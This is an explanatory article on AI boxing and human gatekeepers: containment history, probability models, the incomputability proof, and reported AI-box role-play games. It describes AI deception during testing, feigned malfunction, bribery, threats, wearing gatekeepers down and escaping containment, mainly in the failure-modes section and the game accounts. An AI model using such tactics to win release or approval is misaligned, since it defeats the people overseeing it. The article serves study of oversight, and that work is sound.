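# Human gatekeepers against a persuasive AI: training, procedures, and whether human oversight can be the main defence against a superintelligence

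## The proposal: a person decides whether the AI gets out

AI boxing, or AI containment, is a proposed way to control an advanced artificial intelligence. The AI's developers run it in a *box*, an isolated computer system from which it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. A *gatekeeper*, the person at the other end of the channel, must consent before anyone releases the AI or lets it take a consequential action.

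Most of the debate concerns *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion. This makes the gatekeeper's job difficult, because the AI that needs their consent would be better at winning it than anyone they have ever met. Nobody has tested a trained gatekeeper against such a system, so the evidence comes from weaker persuaders and from other jobs in which people guard something valuable or supervise a machine.

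### Why build an AI and then confine it

Developers need to test a system before they trust it, but testing a capable enough system can itself be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) illustrate this in *The AGI Containment Problem* with an AI that learns to play the video game Super Mario Brothers and has no goal except a high score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold. A capable AI could find the same bugs. If the software around the game could register a still higher score, the AI would have a reason to look for flaws there too. It might then run code on the server, where it could discover the internet and many other Mario games with scores it could raise. The AI would do all this just to increase its score, and the developers would learn that the test was unsafe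 by running it.

A box is meant to make such a test survivable. Babcock and colleagues want it to block every unintended channel, keep the AI from altering the logs that developers read, and let developers shut the system down and restore the hardware afterwards. Unplugging the network cable does only part of this, because an AI on a disconnected machine could still tamper with the test results.

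The other reason to confine an AI is to use it safely. People want a superintelligence for what it could produce, such as a cure or an engineering design, and a box seems to offer the product without the danger. But the box needs an opening for the product to reach them. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an extreme case in which the computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them. The AI inside would be harmless, but also worthless to the people who paid for it.

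Developers therefore have to trade safety against usefulness when they decide how much the AI can communicate. They could limit it to a few multiple-choice answers, which leaves it little room to persuade anyone. Babcock and colleagues call such measures *heavy* containment, because they severely reduce the AI's usefulness, and contrast them with *light* measures, which are about as much trouble to use as an ordinary software library. Competition pushes developers towards light containment. Letting the AI talk freely with a person is less restrictive than sealing it off completely but more restrictive than connecting it to the internet, and this is the arrangement that calls for a gatekeeper.

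### What the gatekeeper decides

The most an AI can ask for is release, meaning that someone copies it to an open network or removes the restrictions on the machine where it runs. It can also ask for less, such as a connection to one website, approval of a plan, or permission to run a piece of code. In each case, the staff or the software withhold some power until the gatekeeper agrees. The gatekeeper can reconsider a refusal later but can't reverse some approvals, because an AI that has copied itself to other computers no longer needs anyone's consent.

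A gatekeeper can release the AI without agreeing to let it out, by granting a smaller request. In 2002, Yudkowsky gave the examples of accepting a complicated blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device and granting "input-only" internet access, under which the AI may fetch web pages but supposedly cannot send anything. Fetching a page requires sending a request to the computer that hosts it, and an AI that can word its requests freely can put messages in them.

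The proposal also assumes that only the person authorised to release the AI is able to do so, which may be false in practice. Yudkowsky remarks that if security were lax enough, an AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. Even thorough training of the gatekeeper would not help if the AI could persuade someone else to release it.

### How the idea developed

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem before anyone applied it to superintelligence. *The AI containment problem*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas, traces it to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to confine a program while it runs. The difficulty, then and now, is that a program can send information through things its designers had not thought of as channels. For instance, a program that controls a processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse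 code.

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines of superhuman intelligence so that people could examine their results and use them safely. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge rejected this idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of their own time they would surely find a way out. At that ratio, a minute that the gatekeeper spends reading a message gives the AI almost two years to prepare the next one. Vinge regarded this as the weak case, since it supposes an ordinary mind running fast. He thought a mind of higher quality would differ from ours more profoundly, though he admitted that he could not say how. His analogy doesn't prove that the AI would escape, since a prisoner with unlimited time may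 still be unable to open the door, but it does show why a gatekeeper should not expect to be the AI's equal.

Yudkowsky shifted attention from the hardware containing the AI to the person guarding it. His 2002 page opens with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers. The other replies that humans are not secure, and that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first speaker answers that one can always just say no, whatever the AI writes. Much of the later disagreement is already in this exchange. One side treats refusal as an act of will that no text can prevent, while the other holds that the text would change the gatekeeper's will, so that they would end up wanting to open the box. Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with role-play games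 in which he played the AI, but he himself called the results anecdotal.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" arrangement, in which developers create AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside. He concluded that a perfect version is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that people can observe already affects them, and they can decide to let it out. A system that understood human psychology could work out how to behave so that they would release it, even without talking to them directly. Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what the AI learns about us as well as what it can tell us. He still recommended simulated worlds for early and weaker systems, because he considered this safer than giving them bodies. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated the problem in computer security terms and proposed a protocol for tighter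 confinement. He claimed only that it might delay the harm.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, studied *oracle AI*, a boxed system that does nothing except answer questions. They found that even this narrow design would be considerably difficult to control. A year later, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong included human weaknesses among the risks. People remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and may come to depend on the oracle. He still judged oracles strictly safer than general AIs, and thought many more layers of precaution could be added.

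By the middle of the decade, proposals for containment had become less ambitious. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agree with critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They propose using it while developers test other safety properties, such as whether an AI has learned what people value and whether it lets them correct its faults. An AI with both properties would not need containment. Under this plan, a gatekeeper only has to resist the AI's persuasion during testing, which is much less demanding than resisting it indefinitely.

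### The ways a gatekeeper can fail

Argument is one of at least six ways a person could come to agree to let the AI out. People who say they would never agree usually imagine hearing an argument and being unconvinced.

- The AI convinces the gatekeeper. It might point to the diseases it could cure and the people who will die while the committee deliberates. The gatekeeper follows the reasoning, finds it sound and agrees.
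- The AI deceives the gatekeeper about the facts. It may misdescribe a plan, or behave well only because it knows that it is under test. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, include a variant from Bostrom's work, in which the AI pretends to malfunction so that the staff disable the containment themselves.
- The AI wears the gatekeeper down. It does not tire, and the gatekeeper does. The stakes add stress, which Babcock and colleagues expect to raise the risk of mistakes.
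- The AI bribes or threatens the gatekeeper. A system that excels at research or strategy has more to offer than a human briber, and perhaps more to threaten with.
- The gatekeeper becomes attached to the AI, or dependent on it. Months of daily conversation may turn refusal into something that feels like cruelty. A related case needs no effort from the AI at all: an employee decides on ideological grounds that it ought to be free.
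- The gatekeeper approves an action without understanding what it does. The action can look harmless or unrelated, such as plugging in a cable.

Training is most likely to work against pressure that a gatekeeper can notice as it happens. People can learn to recognise a bribe, a threat or their own exhaustion, and can practise breaking off the conversation and reporting it. Attachment to the AI is harder to notice because it grows slowly, but a gatekeeper who expects it has some chance of catching it. Babcock and colleagues also see a practical advantage over ordinary corporate security, because very few people need to talk to the AI and an organisation can choose and prepare them carefully. But they warn that these people would face extremely clever trickery, and in 2017 they knew of no work on countermeasures.

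Training can teach a gatekeeper to refuse whatever the AI says, and a person who manages this is very hard to persuade. But that person will also refuse when the AI is safe and the request is a good one, so a permanent seal would do the same job. A gatekeeper who exercises judgement has to be open to some arguments, and the AI needs to find only one that persuades them when it should not.

Training helps less against deception. A gatekeeper can learn to doubt and to check, but checking requires a source of facts that the AI does not control. Training helps least when the gatekeeper cannot understand what they are approving. The companion page to If Anyone Builds It describes an imagined AI that may speak to only one person, Alice, and is supposed to produce miraculous new technology through her. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, because if people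 understood them they would not have needed the AI. The AI is then acting through her, even if she is incorruptible, alert and well rested. More technical education would help her with designs that a human expert can follow, but a superintelligence is valuable mainly for designs that experts cannot follow.

### Raising resistance, and relying on it

Whether training and procedures can make people harder to persuade is a separate question from whether they can do so well enough for the gatekeeper to be the *main defence*. The main defence is the safeguard whose failure alone would let the catastrophe happen. A course that halves the number of people who give in to a skilled human manipulator would be a real success, but it might still be of little use against a superintelligence.

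A fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures lead to an accident, shows the difference between a main defence and one layer among several. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence, a catastrophe requires all six of the following conditions. It must be possible for an AI to improve itself to superintelligence, and someone must build the AI that does so. Containment must fail. The developers' attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Persuading a gatekeeper to release the AI is one of several ways containment can fail. If any of the other five conditions is absent, the gatekeeper's mistake doesn't lead to a catastrophe. If all five are present, only containment can prevent one, and if the gatekeeper can open the box alone, prevention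 depends on the gatekeeper's decision.

The same training can therefore be well worth having in one laboratory and reckless to rely on in another, depending on what other safeguards contain the AI and how much more capable it is than the person it is talking to.

### Connected agents in place of a sealed box

Current practice looks little like the sealed room of the early proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea that laboratories would keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint". According to the If Anyone Builds It page, developers train AIs on computers with internet connections, let them run arbitrary code, and link them to users' email, photos and calendars, because an AI with such access earns more money. A company that withheld this access would expect to lose ground to competitors that allowed it. Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued that boxing cannot work and are not neutral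 observers of the industry, but they are right that developers connect AIs to the internet. AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, are ordinary commercial products.

Gatekeepers still exist, but their work has changed. Many agents ask a person before they run a command, send a message or spend money. Under the definition used here, that person is a gatekeeper whenever the action is consequential, even though the agent is already on the network and nobody will ask them whether to release it. They are usually a customer or an employee with other things to do, and no one has screened or trained them for the role. They see one step at a time, so they may not see what a series of steps does together. Some actions never reach a person, because AI systems now act far too often for people to monitor them effectively. An agent hardly needs to be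 persuasive to get a harmful action through, because a tired user may click "approve" on a command they have not understood.

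## What theory says about a human judge facing an abler persuader

A gatekeeper may talk to one boxed AI for months or approve an agent's actions all day. Both involve making the same kind of decision repeatedly, so a small chance of error each time can become a large chance of at least one error.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability *p* of ending in a wrongful release, and that the outcome of one conversation doesn't affect the next. The gatekeeper gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* conversations with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrongful release is therefore

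1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of a wrongful release in a single conversation, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one wrongful release over 1,000 conversations is about 63%. Training that halves *p* reduces this to about 39%. To bring it down to 1%, training would have to cut *p* a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows *p* for any real gatekeeper. *p* is also harder to estimate than the failure rate of a machine part, because it depends partly on what the AI chooses to do. Engineers can test a thousand valves and count the failures. But an AI that is trying to get out can behave well for months and save its best attempt for the person, hour and request that give it the best chance, so a long run of safe conversations is weak evidence about the next one.

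Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination is Impossible* that a confined AI will eventually escape if its chance of escape in any period is above zero. They imagine a message from extraterrestrials that contains an AI. A government runs it on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity in return. One night it tells a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her in return for something small. News leaks out, and a movement forms on Earth in favour of freeing the AI.

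That conclusion requires the chance to stay above some fixed level. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Real precautions may or may not improve that quickly. The long-run chance also matters less to a laboratory that needs the box for only a few months of tests. Hippke and Learned themselves think the risk from such a message is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they encourage people to read it.

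### Adding a second gatekeeper

Under a *two-person rule*, a critical action, such as a release, requires the agreement of two authorised people. If each gatekeeper has a chance *p* of failing in a conversation, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both fail in the same conversation is *p*², or one in a million when *p* is 0.1%. Over 1,000 conversations, the risk that both fail together at least once is about 0.1%, compared with a 63% risk of at least one failure for a single gatekeeper.

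Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose 10% of each gatekeeper's failures have a common cause, such as an argument that would convince either of them. Both then fail together in about one conversation in 10,000, and the risk over 1,000 conversations rises to about 10%. Adding a third gatekeeper would hardly reduce this risk if the same argument convinced that person too. The benefit of extra people therefore depends mostly on how differently they fail, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

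Two gatekeepers can easily share a weakness. They may have taken the same course, work to the same deadline, and rely on the same facts, some of which come from the AI. One can also persuade the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has an advantage in conversations between strangers, but that this advantage may not hold against human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A sceptical colleague may therefore be a good counterweight to the AI, but a colleague whom the AI has convinced can argue its case to a second gatekeeper who trusts them.

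Adding gatekeepers increases the risk if any one of them can release the AI alone. In a company with 100 gatekeepers, each with a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one gives in is again about 63%, and the AI may work out which ones to approach.

### The cost of refusing

A gatekeeper who refuses every request is no more useful than a sealed box. One who approves only some requests can err by approving a harmful request or refusing a good one.

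Suppose an AI makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A gatekeeper who catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones will approve 1 harmful request and refuse about 50 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 refusals prevent harm. Colleagues who review the refusals will see mostly mistakes and lost work, and will probably press the gatekeeper to be more lenient. One harmful approval in 1,000 requests may be acceptable if it lets through faulty code that someone can withdraw, but not if it releases a superintelligence.

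The gatekeeper can instead become stricter. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such decisions, offers a simple way to estimate how many more good requests the gatekeeper would then refuse. It assumes that each request looks suspicious to some degree, and that the levels of suspicion for good and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The gatekeeper refuses everything above some threshold. The results below assume that the gatekeeper in the example lowers the threshold but gets no better or worse at telling the requests apart.

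| Share of harmful requests the gatekeeper catches | Harmful requests approved, on average | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | about 50 |
| 99% | 0.1 | about 270 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | about 560 |
| 100% (refuses everything) | 0 | 990 |

Training can therefore improve a gatekeeper's record in two ways. It can make them more suspicious, which moves them down the table, or better at distinguishing harmful requests from good ones, which improves the whole table. An experiment that counts only how often people resist persuasion can't show which of these happened.

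Whereas better judgement separates the two curves, an abler AI pushes them together by making its harmful requests look more like its good ones. If the curves coincide, even a calm, honest and well-trained gatekeeper who wants to catch 90% of the harmful requests has to refuse 90% of the good ones.

### Could a superintelligence persuade anyone?

Some people think a superintelligence could persuade anyone, in which case *p* might be close to 1 whatever the training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interest. The comparison makes the idea easier to imagine, but adults have advantages over children besides intelligence. Children depend on adults and often have no other source of facts, while a laboratory can give its gatekeeper independent advisers. Adults also quite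 often fail to persuade children.

An AI can persuade a particular gatekeeper only if some message or series of messages would persuade that person, and the AI can find it and deliver it before someone stops the conversation.

If no message would persuade the gatekeeper, greater intelligence won't help the AI find one. A person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose to a superintelligence, because there is no winning line against perfect play. We don't know whether any message could overcome a firm human refusal. People do abandon deeply held beliefs, but often after years of experience that no text on a screen could reproduce. The case is much clearer for smaller requests. A gatekeeper who approves good requests will also approve a harmful one that looks the same to them, so the AI doesn't need an extraordinary argument to get it through.

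Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, models persuasion by information mathematically and proves that persuasive messages are hard to discover but easy to adopt once someone else supplies them. Discovering them is *NP-hard*. Computer scientists know of no method that solves such problems quickly in every case, although checking a proposed solution may be quick. Wojtowicz suggests that this helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. A gatekeeper may know every fact that the AI mentions and still never have combined them as the AI does.

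The search is hard for machines too, so the proof does not show that the AI would win. But NP-hardness is about the hardest cases as problems grow larger, and the AI needs only one message that works on one person. With more computing power, it can search further than any human persuader.

The AI also needs to know whom it is talking to. An AI trained on human writing may understand people in general very well, but much of what decides an individual's response is hidden from it, such as their mood, their private loyalties and what a colleague said at lunch. Vinge's prisoner, which thinks a million times faster than its jailers, can prepare many replies between messages, but it cannot observe the gatekeeper any faster because the gatekeeper's answers still arrive at human speed. Each answer reveals something, so the AI's knowledge of the gatekeeper improves if it can remember past conversations.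 Hiding the gatekeeper's identity and erasing the AI's memory would slow its learning.

The number of attempts matters as well. Some people are harder to persuade than others, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a failed attempt may reveal part of the AI's plan. This changes the arithmetic of repetition. Suppose that in each conversation the AI has a probability *s* of succeeding and a probability *d* that someone catches it and shuts it down for good. Even with unlimited conversations, its chance of ever succeeding is

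*s* / (*s* + *d*)

If *s* is 0.1% and *d* is 1%, this is about 9%. Without detection, success would eventually be certain. Doubling the chance of catching an attempt helps exactly as much as halving the chance of giving in, and either lowers the figure to just under 5%. Teaching gatekeepers to recognise and report manipulation may therefore be as useful as teaching them to resist it.

The benefit depends on what happens after a report. If the developers restart the same system the next morning, the AI has lost very little. Detection also works badly against influence that never looks like an attempt to persuade. The paper describes an AI that earns a person's trust over a long period and then, when they are already choosing between two actions, nudges them towards the one that suits its plan.

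### Reasons to expect limits

The danger from a superhuman persuader doesn't depend on a magic phrase. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) defines such a persuader as one meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The definition does not require "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack human thinking as malicious code hijacks a program. Relying on people to resist such a persuader could be very dangerous even if it failed with many of them. Sceptics give several reasons to think that persuasion has limits which no amount of intelligence removes. One is that a healthy person won't kill themselves because of ten well-chosen words. This is a good objection to the idea of a magic phrase, but a superhuman persuader would have months to work in and would be asking for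 something far easier to grant than a suicide.

People also differ, so an argument that persuades one gatekeeper may fail on another. As the earlier calculations show, this protects a laboratory only if several different people must all agree. If any one of them can act alone, these differences give the AI a better chance of finding someone it can persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes two more limits on persuasion. A persuasive AI may not be able to reach its targets, and people may come to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from a machine. The evidence for the second limit is weak so far, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Neither limit helps gatekeepers much, because they already know they are talking to an AI and their job is to read what it writes. A gatekeeper can walk away from any one conversation,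 but somebody has to read the AI's work if the laboratory wants to use it.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are more often stubborn than gullible. In 2011 he and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning serves mainly to produce and evaluate arguments, and on their account people are much more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. Stubbornness is a real obstacle for an AI that argues for its release to a gatekeeper who firmly opposes it, but less of an obstacle when the AI asks for approval of a technical step on which the gatekeeper has no settled opinion. The AI can also exploit stubbornness by presenting its request as a consequence of what the gatekeeper already believes.

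The simplest defence is a fixed refusal. The gatekeeper can say, "I can't find the mistake in your argument, and the answer is still no." Being cleverer doesn't directly help the AI, because the decision no longer depends on the quality of the argument. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would change the gatekeeper's will. It might convince the gatekeeper that this case is an exception the rule's writers failed to foresee. Or it might instead persuade the manager who can change the rule.

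The case for always refusing is strongest for a short list of requests that should never be granted, such as a connection to an open network. But a laboratory that knows the answer in advance can build a system with no network hardware instead of relying on a gatekeeper to refuse. For all other requests, the gatekeeper has to use judgement, and we can't tell from theory alone how good that judgement would be against an abler persuader.

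### The proof that containment is incomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers what looks like a stronger result, a mathematical proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The proof comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can calculate given unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

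The proof shows that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist. It has four steps.

1. Suppose that someone has a harm-checker that can read any program, together with its input, and always report correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
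3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
4. This would work for every *T*, which contradicts Turing's proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case, and that in practice people can at best hope for an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

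Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge thought that many press reports overstated the proof. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but explains that engineers need to judge only the one in front of them. Similarly, no general method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since developers could in principle build a highly capable AI that does not. It adds that a real AI might still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

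An example in the original paper now supports this reply. A *busy beaver* is a very simple abstract computer that runs for as long as possible, for its size, before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues could report only the longest-running machine then known with five internal states, which stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers proved that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs for longer. They solved this instance even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

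*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) criticises another part of the mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a 1953 extension of Turing's result, to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent or harmful. Fox finds that the theorem does not in general apply to such traits, so deciding whether a machine is contained or moral is not necessarily logically impossible. It may still be impossible in practice for a system of realistic size.

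The proof's definition of containment matters more to a gatekeeper than either criticism. It requires a strategy that blocks the AI whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. A gatekeeper who refuses everything fails this standard by blocking harmless actions, but approves nothing harmful. The proof rules out a checker that never makes either kind of mistake, but a cautious gatekeeper can accept many mistaken refusals to avoid mistaken approvals.

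The result matters most in practice when an AI asks permission to run code it has written. No software can correctly sort all possible code into safe and unsafe. The gatekeeper can still approve only code simple enough to verify, though this makes the AI less useful. The proof does not involve persuasion, and it provides no estimate of how often a particular person would give in to the AI.

### Bostrom's view of containment

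In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classes boxing as a form of *capability control*, or preventing harm by limiting what an AI can do. The alternative, which researchers now usually call *alignment*, is to shape what the AI wants so that its goals are compatible with human interests. According to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom stresses that even small interactions between a boxed AI and the world are hard to eliminate.

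Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give two reasons not to depend on confinement. First, confinement sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and we should not be confident that humans would win. Second, it may only delay the danger, because other teams are probably close behind the one that built the box and may be less careful. The second reason would apply even if nobody could persuade the gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper guards only one AI. The reading group's guide suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could help people reach a more stable situation before a less careful team catches up.

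Bostrom and Muehlhauser accept confinement as an extra precaution while developers work on a safe AI, but Bostrom objects to treating it as a permanent solution. In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), he compares a superintelligence to a genie in a bottle and predicts that "sooner or later, it will out". He therefore wants developers to build an AI that would still be safe after it escaped, because it shared our values.

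## Role-play games in which one person plays the AI

Theory does not settle whether any text could overcome a firm refusal to release an AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to answer the question with a role-play game he called the AI-box experiment. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

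The game was aimed narrowly at people who kept saying that they could not imagine anything, even from a superhuman AI, that would persuade them against their will. Yudkowsky told a mailing list that year that he wanted to show they were wrong. A single game in which the gatekeeper releases the AI is some evidence that they were, because a person who gives in to another human has little reason to expect to resist a more capable AI. Estimating how often gatekeepers fail would take many more games, under much better conditions.

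### The rules

Yudkowsky played his first two games with no agreed rules except secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He then wrote a protocol for later players:

- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does a smaller concession, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape.
- The AI player may lie and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer bribes or make threats in the real world.
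- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up. They may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides how tests and events in the story turn out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say that the AI has supplied one. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends or a committee.
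- The players publish only the outcome, unless both agree to reveal more.

Some of these rules make the gatekeeper's job easier than it would be in a laboratory. A gatekeeper can win by typing "no" every few minutes for two hours, and can grant dangerous requests without losing. In one game the gatekeeper kept the AI in the box but gave it nearly everything a real AI would have needed: hospital databases, live video from people's phones, and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere.

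Other rules take away most of what a laboratory could give its gatekeeper, such as colleagues, independent test results, a night's sleep and the power to switch the AI off. The game therefore tests one person's will and provides little evidence about a well-designed procedure. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which several gatekeepers must all agree, but said he had no time to run it himself.

### Yudkowsky's five games

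Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002. Yudkowsky promised him $10 if he kept the AI in the box, and Russell let it out. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew Russell had lost and still could not imagine what would persuade him to let the AI out, but he did so too.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, reports three more games but gives no dates for them. By then people were offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has never explained how he won, except to say that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

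Yudkowsky's results got worse when the stakes rose. Russell and McFadzean had only a few dollars to gain by holding out, while the later gatekeepers had thousands to lose by giving in. The one later gatekeeper who gave in said afterwards that he had meant to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. But the gatekeepers' attitudes also differed. Yudkowsky thought the later ones were merely curious, whereas the first two had sincerely believed that nothing could persuade them. Five games are too few to show whether the higher stakes caused the worse results.

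### Later players

Most of the later reports come from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The most active player was a member called Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September he won one game in each role, which he describes in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. As gatekeeper, he persuaded the AI player to concede after 80 minutes. As the AI, he defeated SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won every previous game. SoundLogic lost $40 on the game.

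Tuxedage changed the rules before he beat SoundLogic. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper answer every message with a single letter while reading other web pages. Under Tuxedage's rules, the gatekeeper must consider and answer each message, and may do nothing else during the game. This rules out the easiest defence, ignoring the AI, so his results are hard to compare with Yudkowsky's. But his version is closer to a real gatekeeper's job, because a laboratory gains nothing from an AI whose messages nobody reads.

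To prepare, he researched SoundLogic's personality and ethical views and wrote a script of 30 to 40 possible approaches, which mixed argument with emotional pressure. He expected to have time for seven or eight at most. He delivered them quickly so that SoundLogic could not consider each one carefully, and compared the method to speed chess.

Tuxedage then lost twice to gatekeepers who had agreed to pay $750 if they released him. Alexei, a forum member, held out for two and a half hours, and an anonymous player held out for five. Tuxedage later won once more, also against an anonymous gatekeeper. In all, he won two of his five games as the AI.

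Few players have let outsiders read a game that the AI won. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) published most of the transcript of one, with the gatekeeper's consent. pinkgothic, an experienced online role-player, played the AI, expected to lose, and relied mainly on an appeal to compassion. The gatekeeper released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed limit. He had already won by then but had not looked at the clock.

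Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch thought it was impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability, since the rules allow a gatekeeper to ignore even a flawless argument. The game lasted about four hours and ended with Datawitch releasing the AI. No money was at stake, and Datawitch has kept the conversation secret.

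AI players have also failed badly. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, an AI player called Double threatened to flood the chat with disgusting text until the gatekeeper gave in. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged". The threat was a bluff and Double had no other plan, so little else happened before Double forfeited. The AI player who obtained the nanobots found their own game frustrating too. The gatekeeper used up most of the time by behaving like a bureaucracy, referring suggestions to imaginary colleagues or announcing that the law forbade them.

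### Why the results give no success rate

The table lists the games that players have reported in some detail.

| Date | AI player | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | $20 | Released |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky | Thousands of dollars | Released |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky (two games) | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper held, both times |
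| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Unknown | Gatekeeper held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | None | AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | $40 | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage (two games) | $750 | Gatekeeper held, both times |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Unknown | Released |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | None | Released |
| 2015 or later | Double | None | AI player forfeited |
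| 2024 | Ra, against Datawitch | None | Released |

The gatekeeper released the AI in seven of these 14 games, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often gatekeepers fail, because the players were self-selected and two AI players account for ten of the games. Yudkowsky accepted his first opponents because they were sure they could not lose, and Tuxedage picked some of his because they offered the most money.

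People also report selectively, because a surprising defeat makes a better story than a gatekeeper saying no for two hours. At least two readers of Datawitch's account mentioned that they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered whether such predictable wins go unreported. SoundLogic's earlier wins are also missing from the table. Tuxedage thought in 2013 that a great many games had taken place and that only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI. Some missing games may instead raise the AI's win rate. One of Tuxedage's readers vaguely remembered a series in which all but one gatekeeper had let the AI out, but could not find it again.

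For the same reasons, the table can't show how much the money at stake affects the result. Gatekeepers who stood to lose $750 or more released the AI in one game out of five, compared with five out of seven when the stakes were $40 or less. People may resist better when they have more to lose, but so few games between very different players could easily produce the same pattern by chance.

### What changed the gatekeepers' minds

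The gatekeepers who lost rarely say that a particular argument convinced them. Datawitch was exhausted by the end and still could not quite believe what had happened. pinkgothic's gatekeeper felt that he had run out of reasons to keep the AI in the box, or had lost track of them. SoundLogic found Tuxedage far more manipulative than expected, but was mostly impressed afterwards, when looking at the whole plan from outside.

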